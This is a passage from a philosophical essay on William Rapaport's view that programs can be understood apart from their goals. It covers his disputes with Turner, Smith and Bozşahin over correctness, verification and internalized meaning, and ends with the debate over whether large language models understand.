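Rapaport was less cautious after the lecture. In his 2018 reply to the cognitive scientist Cem Bozşahin, he used the chess and hollandaise cases to argue that an algorithm can be separated from its goal. He added that computers deal only with the algorithm. Raymond Turner of the University of Essex asked in his book *Computational Artifacts* (2018) whether one can analyse what programs are without mentioning their intended function. Rapaport answered in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* (2019) that one can, and that programs have the form "Do A", where A is the algorithm.

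Rapaport accepts that companies design commercial programs for a purpose, which they set out in a specification. But he argues that we can study a program apart from that purpose, much as we can study a sentence apart from the thought its speaker meant to express. People can also write programs with no purpose in mind. A program that performs arbitrary, unrelated arithmetic on its input is still a program, just as Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" still consists of sentences. Rapaport also borrows Dennett's point that evolution can be an algorithmic process that produced human beings without being an algorithm *for* producing them.

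An anecdote that Rapaport tells in both papers is harder to fit with this position. His wife had opened a restaurant and written detailed instructions for each morning's paperwork and banking. When he tried to follow them, he found gaps, and he felt he needed to know the goal to fill them. This disturbed him, because he tends to think that an algorithm should need no purpose clause. He explains that she had given him only a sketch of an algorithm, and that if she had filled in every detail, he would not have had to ask why he was doing anything.

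That explanation lets him keep his claim about execution. It also suggests that the purpose matters earlier, when someone has to fill the gaps before a machine can run the procedure. Most ways of filling them would leave the restaurant's accounts wrong, so the person choosing among them needs to know the goal, even if the finished instructions never mention it.

Turner's main concern is correctness. In *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts* (2013), he argues that without a notion of a program being correct relative to a specification, any program would be as good as any other. He treats programs and programming languages as technical artifacts, which people make for a purpose, like kettles and bicycles. Doing arithmetic by accident does not make an object a calculator. In his view, descriptions of an artifact's function and structure together determine which artifact it is, so the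 chess program and the war program would be two artifacts.

*Computational Intention* (Turner 2020) explains how a specification gets its authority. It begins with the definition of the greatest common divisor, which by itself is only mathematics. The definition becomes a specification when someone decides that it is to govern a program. The program is then correct if any number it returns, when given two numbers, is their greatest common divisor.

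Turner contrasts this with a case in which someone finds the program on a scrap of paper, runs it on several inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition now serves as a theory of the program. The condition is the same as before, but when it fails, people revise the theory, whereas they would correct the program if the definition were a specification. Neither the code nor the definition determines which they should do.

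An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* supports Turner's point with a passage from the philosopher Saul Kripke. According to Kripke, the physical machine alone does not determine whether it has malfunctioned. We would normally say that a machine has malfunctioned when its wires melt or its gears slip, but if its designer intended to make use of melting wires, a machine whose wires melt would be working perfectly.

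Rapaport says that a program intended to compute one function may compute another and still be a perfectly good expression of an algorithm. He puts "incorrectly" in quotation marks, but he needs the intended function to explain the word. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports an exchange on the same issue. Peter Suber argued that without goals nobody could assess whether a program is correct, and Rapaport replied that a machine does not need goals to carry out the program. Rapaport's reply is true but doesn't address Suber's point, which was about assessing programs.

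Rapaport's claim that a program without a purpose is still a program is therefore compatible with Turner's claim that nobody could call such a program incorrect. Turner's example of a program found on a scrap of paper slightly supports Rapaport, because the finder can run and study the program without knowing its purpose. But the example doesn't show that the program has no purpose, since whoever wrote it presumably had one in mind.

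### Do the instructions need a meaning?

Turner's 2018 book also raises a problem about blind execution, in a passage Rapaport quotes at length. Turing's basic instructions, such as printing a mark, are supposed to need no thought. If they have meanings, Turner argues, a human computer must have used those meanings to carry them out. If they have none, whole programs are meaningless too, because programs get their meaning from their parts. Turner thinks this conclusion is absurd.

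Rapaport replies that the problem conflates two kinds of meaning. When he used the spreadsheet, he relied on its internal meaning, knowing which cells to click, and not on its external meaning, addition. A program can have internal meaning without external meaning. He also denies that a simple Turing machine follows instructions. Its table of instructions describes its behavior, which results from how its builders wired it.

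### Is implementation a kind of interpretation?

Rapaport and Turner also disagree about implementation, which connects the lower levels of the four-level scheme. In papers from 1999 and 2005, Rapaport argued that implementation is semantic interpretation. His standard examples include expressing an algorithm in a programming language, and compiling and running a program. In each case, something relatively abstract is realised in a particular medium, and he counts the relation between the two as semantic in his broad sense.

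Turner objects that this view reverses which rules determine what is correct. Suppose a programmer represents finite sets as lists. A set has no order, so {3, 5} and {5, 3} are the same set, but the lists (3, 5) and (5, 3) are different. A correct implementation has to treat the two lists as equal, so the rules for sets determine what the lists must do. Turner argues that if the lists gave the sets their meaning, the rules for lists would instead determine what is correct for sets.

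Rapaport answers that he never claimed that an implementation defines what it implements. The lists only have to preserve the rules for sets, and a programmer who knows lists better can still use them to understand sets.

Turner and Rapaport disagree partly because Turner expects semantics to set a standard of correctness, while Rapaport expects it to provide understanding. The more familiar domain need not be the one that sets the standard. Turner's objection still reveals a gap in Rapaport's account. Programmers often implement things badly, but the account does not allow for incorrect implementations, according to a criticism by the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To call a list a bad implementation of a set, one has to decide that the set is the standard, and the relation between the two domains does not settle that.

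Rapaport finds some common ground in Turner's remark that either side of such a pair can take priority, depending on which one a person uses to evaluate the other. Turner says this choice determines what is function and what is structure. Rapaport takes this to suggest that one person's function might be another's structure. If so, he writes, the goal G and the algorithm A may not be "so different after all".

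## Putting the world into the program

A goal such as stacking blocks lies outside the computer, so a program can run exactly as written and still fail to achieve it. Rapaport once watched this happen at a demonstration of a robot that moved blocks. The robot picked up a block that was out of place and then dropped it, but the program carried on as if the robot were still holding it. The program relied on an incomplete model of the world, which assumed that every action succeeds. Rapaport says nothing was wrong with the surroundings, unlike in the case of hollandaise on the Moon.

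### Smith's gap between model and world

Rapaport takes his account of such failures from the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

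Designers of a computer system must decide which features of the world it will represent. A program that controls drug doses might represent a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, and cyclists have trouble with them because a bicycle contains too little. Smith thinks such omissions are unavoidable, because a model that left nothing out would be too complicated to use. But a system's actions affect the whole of whatever it acts on, including the features its model omits. A drug, for example, enters the whole patient.

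Smith points out that model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, relates descriptions and programs to models but does not explain how models correspond to the world. In 1985 he wrote that nobody had a theory of that correspondence. The lack of one causes little trouble in mathematics, which studies abstract structures.

It matters much more for program verification, the attempt to prove programs correct. Such a proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy a specification, which is a formal description of the desired behaviour. Smith's example is a program that should factor a number C. The specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1 as an answer, the program could still return −1 and −14. Each proof is sound, but the specification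 does not match what the programmer wanted.

The program and the specification also share a model, so a proof that they agree can't reveal a fault in the model. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof about the Thule program would have alerted anyone to the moon. He therefore proposes calling such proofs proofs of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. In a critical discussion of the paper, Peter Ladkin calls Smith's conclusion drastic and reads him as claiming that a design based on a model can't be rigorously verified. But Smith thinks the proofs are useful, because trying to construct one often exposes careless assumptions.

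Rapaport compares Smith with James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that one can prove that a computer will execute the instruction RING BELL but not that a bell will ring. A wire might be broken, or the bell might have no clapper. Both men conclude that program verification fails. According to Rapaport, Fetzer's reason is that computing is about the world, which may not behave as expected, while Smith's is that computing works on a model, which may not match the world. A sound wire and clapper would rule out Fetzer's examples but not Smith's problem, since a moonrise could still set off a missile alarm.

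Sensors and users let a program take in information while it is running, which an ordinary Turing machine cannot do because all its data are on the tape at the start. Rapaport imagines a student's program that repeatedly asks a user for two numbers and prints their greatest common divisor. A Turing machine can do each calculation, but not the loop that waits for the user. Turing modelled such outside sources of information as "oracles", and Rapaport remarks that computer users are oracles. A Turing machine could simulate everything a cash machine had done once the day was over and all the inputs were known, but it could not handle withdrawals as customers made them. Rapaport concludes that computing has to interact with the world, but that the computation and the interaction remain distinct.

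The block-moving robot might have succeeded with feedback, which would have required a sensor to detect the dropped block and instructions for dealing with the error. But a sensor does not remove Smith's problem. The Thule station's radar worked, but the system misinterpreted the signals.

### Three forms of internalization

Rapaport suggests that we can make programs more likely to achieve their goals through internalization, which means bringing something from outside a system into it as additional symbols. He applies the term to goals, names and perception.

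Rapaport's colleague Stuart Shapiro recommends internalizing goals. He accepts the form "To G, do P" but requires G to include everything relevant, as in "To make hollandaise sauce on Earth, do P" or "To find the GCD of 2 integers in base-10, do Q". The programmer writes these clauses as preconditions, which must be true when the program starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it ends. A proof can show that if the preconditions hold, the program will bring about the postconditions. The instructions can also be conditional, so that the program does P if the cook is on Earth and something else if the cook is on the Moon, perhaps only displaying an error message. Rapaport compares this to the alternative directions he has heard come with cake mixes sold in Denver, a mile above sea level.

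Smith agrees with Shapiro that designers have to model the relevant surroundings as well as the device, but he thinks no specification can include, in Shapiro's word, "everything" they want. He imagines someone ordering a refrigerator from an independent supplier. The buyer specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but probably forgets to say that the refrigerator must not fling out projectiles at high speed. The specification also leaves proper use undefined, so a customer might put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature.

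Names internalize the world in a different way. Karel the Robot, a system for teaching programming, has an instruction for turning left but none for turning right. A programmer can define "turnright" as three left turns. Karel then faces the correct way, but has turned 270 degrees anticlockwise instead of 90 degrees clockwise. The name has an external meaning for the programmer, but its only meaning within the program is its connection with the three left turns. Rapaport counts this connection as syntactic semantics.

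Rapaport adds a warning from the AI researcher Drew McDermott that naming a subroutine does not give it the meaning of the name. If the programmer replaced "turnright" with "x17" throughout, Karel would move in the same way. "x17" would still stand for three left turns, but a human reader would no longer see what the instruction was for.

Rapaport also treats perception as internalization. An animal's senses encode outside signals as activity in its nervous system, and a computer encodes input as switch settings. In Rapaport's 2012 reply to Fetzer, a robot with a camera faces a pink ice cube. Its vision system builds a representation of the cube, which the robot associates with a separate representation of the thought "That's a pink ice cube". Rapaport sees no significant difference between this robot and a person looking at the cube, since neither can check their representations against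 the cube itself.

In Karel's case, the three left-turn instructions are already part of the program, so both things being related are inside the system. In the other two cases, the system gains a statement about its location or a representation of an ice cube, but the location and the ice cube themselves stay outside it.

### The union argument

In his 2018 reply to Cem Bozşahin, Rapaport gives a general argument that internalization turns semantics into syntax. It can be set out in six steps:

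1. SYN is a set of symbols, with its own syntax.
2. SEM is a set of meanings, with a syntax of its own.
3. A semantic interpretation relates members of SYN to members of SEM. These relations belong to neither set.
4. U is the union of the two sets (U = SYN ∪ SEM), so it contains every member of both.
5. A relation between a member of SYN and a member of SEM is therefore a relation between two members of U.
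6. Relations among the members of a single domain are syntactic in the broad sense. The semantic interpretation of SYN is therefore part of the syntax of U.

The conclusion follows, but it follows for any two sets. Suppose that SYN contains the Chinese characters in Searle's room and SEM contains the rivers, horses and houses that they stand for. These sets also have a union, and its syntax includes the relations between characters and horses. Forming this union on paper does not help the man in the room understand Chinese, because it does not put the rivers, horses and houses inside a system that can use them.

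Rapaport needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about what a computer or a brain can do, namely that SEM contains internal representatives of things, not the things themselves. He supplies it when he discusses Helen Keller. At first, SYN contains the word spelled into one of her hands, and SEM contains the water on her other hand. He then restates this "more precisely", so that both sets contain neuron firings, which represent the word in SYN and the water in SEM. Both sets are now in Keller's brain, which can relate their members to each other.

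The premise comes from internalism, the first of the three principles of syntactic semantics, so anyone who rejects internalism can accept all six steps and still deny that syntax is enough for understanding. The premise also changes what the argument is about, because the relation that becomes syntactic is between one set of firings and another, while the relation between the second set and actual water remains external.

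### Bozşahin's objection

Bozşahin (2018) argues in *Computers Aren’t Syntax All the Way Down* that computers must have primitives that are not syntactic. A compiler translates a program into simpler languages until it reaches the machine's own instructions, which the circuits carry out. If every symbol needed translating into further symbols, translation would never end and the machine would never do anything. Bozşahin calls the primitives semantic because they do something when a physical device realises them.

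Bozşahin then asks how Keller knew that what happened to one hand was the meaning of what her teacher spelled into the other. If she had been in a Chinese Room, only formal symbols could have entered, and nothing would have distinguished the meanings from the rest. He notes that Keller had already spoken the words "soup" and "water" before she lost her sight and hearing at 17 months. He therefore suggests a less radical explanation of her breakthrough, that she had attached the word "doll" to one particular doll and then realised that it could refer to others. Keller wrote that she was confused when her teacher spelled "doll" while giving her a new doll instead of her usual one.

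Rapaport replies that the question rests on a false assumption, because the water was syntax as well as semantics. The two sets of firings in Keller's brain differed only in their roles. Rapaport adds that these roles can be reversed. He grew up in New York City and did not encounter a real rabbit until much later, so the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits served as his "content".

He also accepts that real water caused some of the firings in Keller's brain. But he says this causal link is not "of computational interest", since where the water came from does not affect how one set of firings relates to the other.

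This reply plausibly describes the relation between the two sets, but it explains less about how one of them came to serve as the meaning. According to Rapaport, Keller already understood water from her experiences with it, and later understood the word in terms of water. Those experiences involved causal contact with water, so even if the causal link is not part of the relation between the firings, it helps explain why Keller had anything to relate the word to.

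Bozşahin's point about primitives needs a separate answer. Rapaport says the basic cases are parts of the syntax that one can understand only through their relations to the whole system. That may explain how a chain of understanding ends, but Bozşahin was asking how a chain of translation ends in something a machine does, and a device can move along a tape without understanding anything. In his 2019 comments on Turner, Rapaport attributes a simple Turing machine's behaviour to its wiring, which seems close to what Bozşahin has in mind.

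### Does internalization close the gap?

Rapaport compares internalization to the Deduction Theorem in logic. According to this theorem, C follows from the premise P exactly when one can prove "if P then C" without assuming P (P ⊢ C if and only if ⊢ P → C). The premise moves into the conclusion as a condition.

The comparison suits Shapiro's tactic, but it also shows the tactic's limits. Let P be "the kitchen is on Earth" and C be "following the recipe produces hollandaise". If C follows from P, a cook can prove "if P, then C" without knowing where the kitchen is. But to conclude from this that the recipe will work, the cook also needs P to be true, and moving P inside the conditional does not make it true. A cook on the Moon can prove the conditional correctly and still fail to make hollandaise.

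A program could check its location with a sensor before starting. It would then be testing whether the sensor's reading was "Earth", but that reading might be inaccurate, so Smith's gap would now lie between the reading and the program's actual location.

Rapaport accepts that internalization has this limit. He takes Smith to have shown that an algorithm's external semantics relates it only to a model of the world, not directly to the world. So the real-world meaning has already been internalized, but the internalization is "necessarily partial and incomplete". He compares the algorithm to someone trying to cross a room by going half the remaining distance at each step. The algorithm may keep getting closer to the world without reaching it, although the physical computer will still do something in the world.

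This does not refute syntactic semantics, since Smith's gap concerns whether a model is right, and a person can understand a false sentence. Smith also thinks people face the same limits as computers, because their reasoning depends on partial models too. Rapaport can welcome that comparison. However, Smith says that action helps to ground people's models in the world, because they learn from the results how good those models were. This makes it harder to dismiss causal links as of no computational interest, at least for a system that has to correct its own mistakes.

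### What the lecture lends to syntactic semantics

Rapaport argues in the lecture that a program can run without external meaning. Searle agrees, and his Chinese Room argument depends on it, so this premise cannot settle whether syntax is enough for understanding. The opening line of *Semantics as Syntax* (Rapaport 2017) states the view Rapaport opposes, that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. Rejecting that view requires an argument about what internal relations can do, not just the fact that a program can run without external meaning.

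Rapaport's examples of internal meaning include the Karel program and a similar Logo program that defines "square". He says that these programs do not understand turning right or squares in the way people do. A program can therefore have syntactic semantics in his sense without understanding much, if anything. He also quotes the historian Michael Mahoney, who wrote that a computer's representations have meaning "to us, not to the computer". Rapaport applies that remark to inherited meaning, which leaves room for indigenous meaning but does not show that indigenous meaning amounts to understanding.

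Rapaport says in the lecture that an AI program running on a robot that passed the Turing test could and should come to understand what it was doing, and he cites his papers from 1988 and 2012 in support. In 2019, he still held that a suitably programmed computer could understand syntactically, but added that "certainly current computers don't understand".

A program described in Rapaport's reply to Bozşahin is a better example than Karel of what internal relations can achieve. It worked out a meaning for the unfamiliar word "brachet" from a passage by Thomas Malory. In the passage, a white brachet runs into a hall beside a hart, a knight carries the brachet off, a lady says it is hers, and it bays. The program also had background statements, including that only small things can be picked up and carried, only valuable things are wanted, and only hounds bay. It inferred that a brachet is a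 small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. The Oxford English Dictionary defines the word as a kind of hound that hunts by scent.

The program did this entirely by relating symbols to other symbols. But it started with words such as "hound" and "bay", and a critic will ask whether it understood those. Rapaport would answer that it could understand them through their relations to its other symbols, but that is the claim in dispute.

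### Language models

The same dispute continues over large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether they understand language. It presents the sceptical case through Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In 1990, Harnad compared a system of symbols defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. His "symbol grounding problem" is the question of how such symbols could get their meaning from something outside language.

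Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, uses Rapaport's theory to argue against the sceptics. Rapaport had replied to Harnad in 1995 that connecting the word "cat" with a cat connects two internal representations, one of the word and one of the animal. This "widens the circle" of words rather than getting us out of it. Havlík concludes that it is a mistake to require language models to link words directly to things, since people do not do so either. He thinks we can justifiably attribute understanding to these models, not just a simulation of it.

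Havlík adds his own argument that syntax always requires some minimal semantic content. In Morse code, for example, one must tell a dot from a dash before applying any rules to them. But by Rapaport's definitions, the difference between a dot and a dash is a relation within a single domain, so it is syntactic, and calling it semantic does not give the code any more meaning.

Keller's case also supports Havlík less than it might seem. A model trained only on text has no counterpart to her representations of water, so some of its words would have to serve as the meanings of others. In Rapaport's rabbit example, words can play that role, but he also had pictures of rabbits.

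Rapaport is more cautious than Havlík. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) says that language models "operate syntactically, not semantically" and that it is "not at all clear" that they understand natural language. He uses "semantics" here only for relations between a system and the outside world, so the first statement does not rule out understanding of the syntactic kind. He also points out that a brain described as a system for firing neurons would sound equally incapable of meaning anything, and asks whether a language model's processing might yield meaning too.

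Rapaport argues that the nature of intelligence matters less than whether people treat a language model as intelligent and take its output at face value. In his view, they have no reason to trust that output, because the most likely next word doesn't necessarily make a sentence true. He illustrates this with another writer's question about whether one is more likely to come across the phrase "pigs fly" or "pigs walk".
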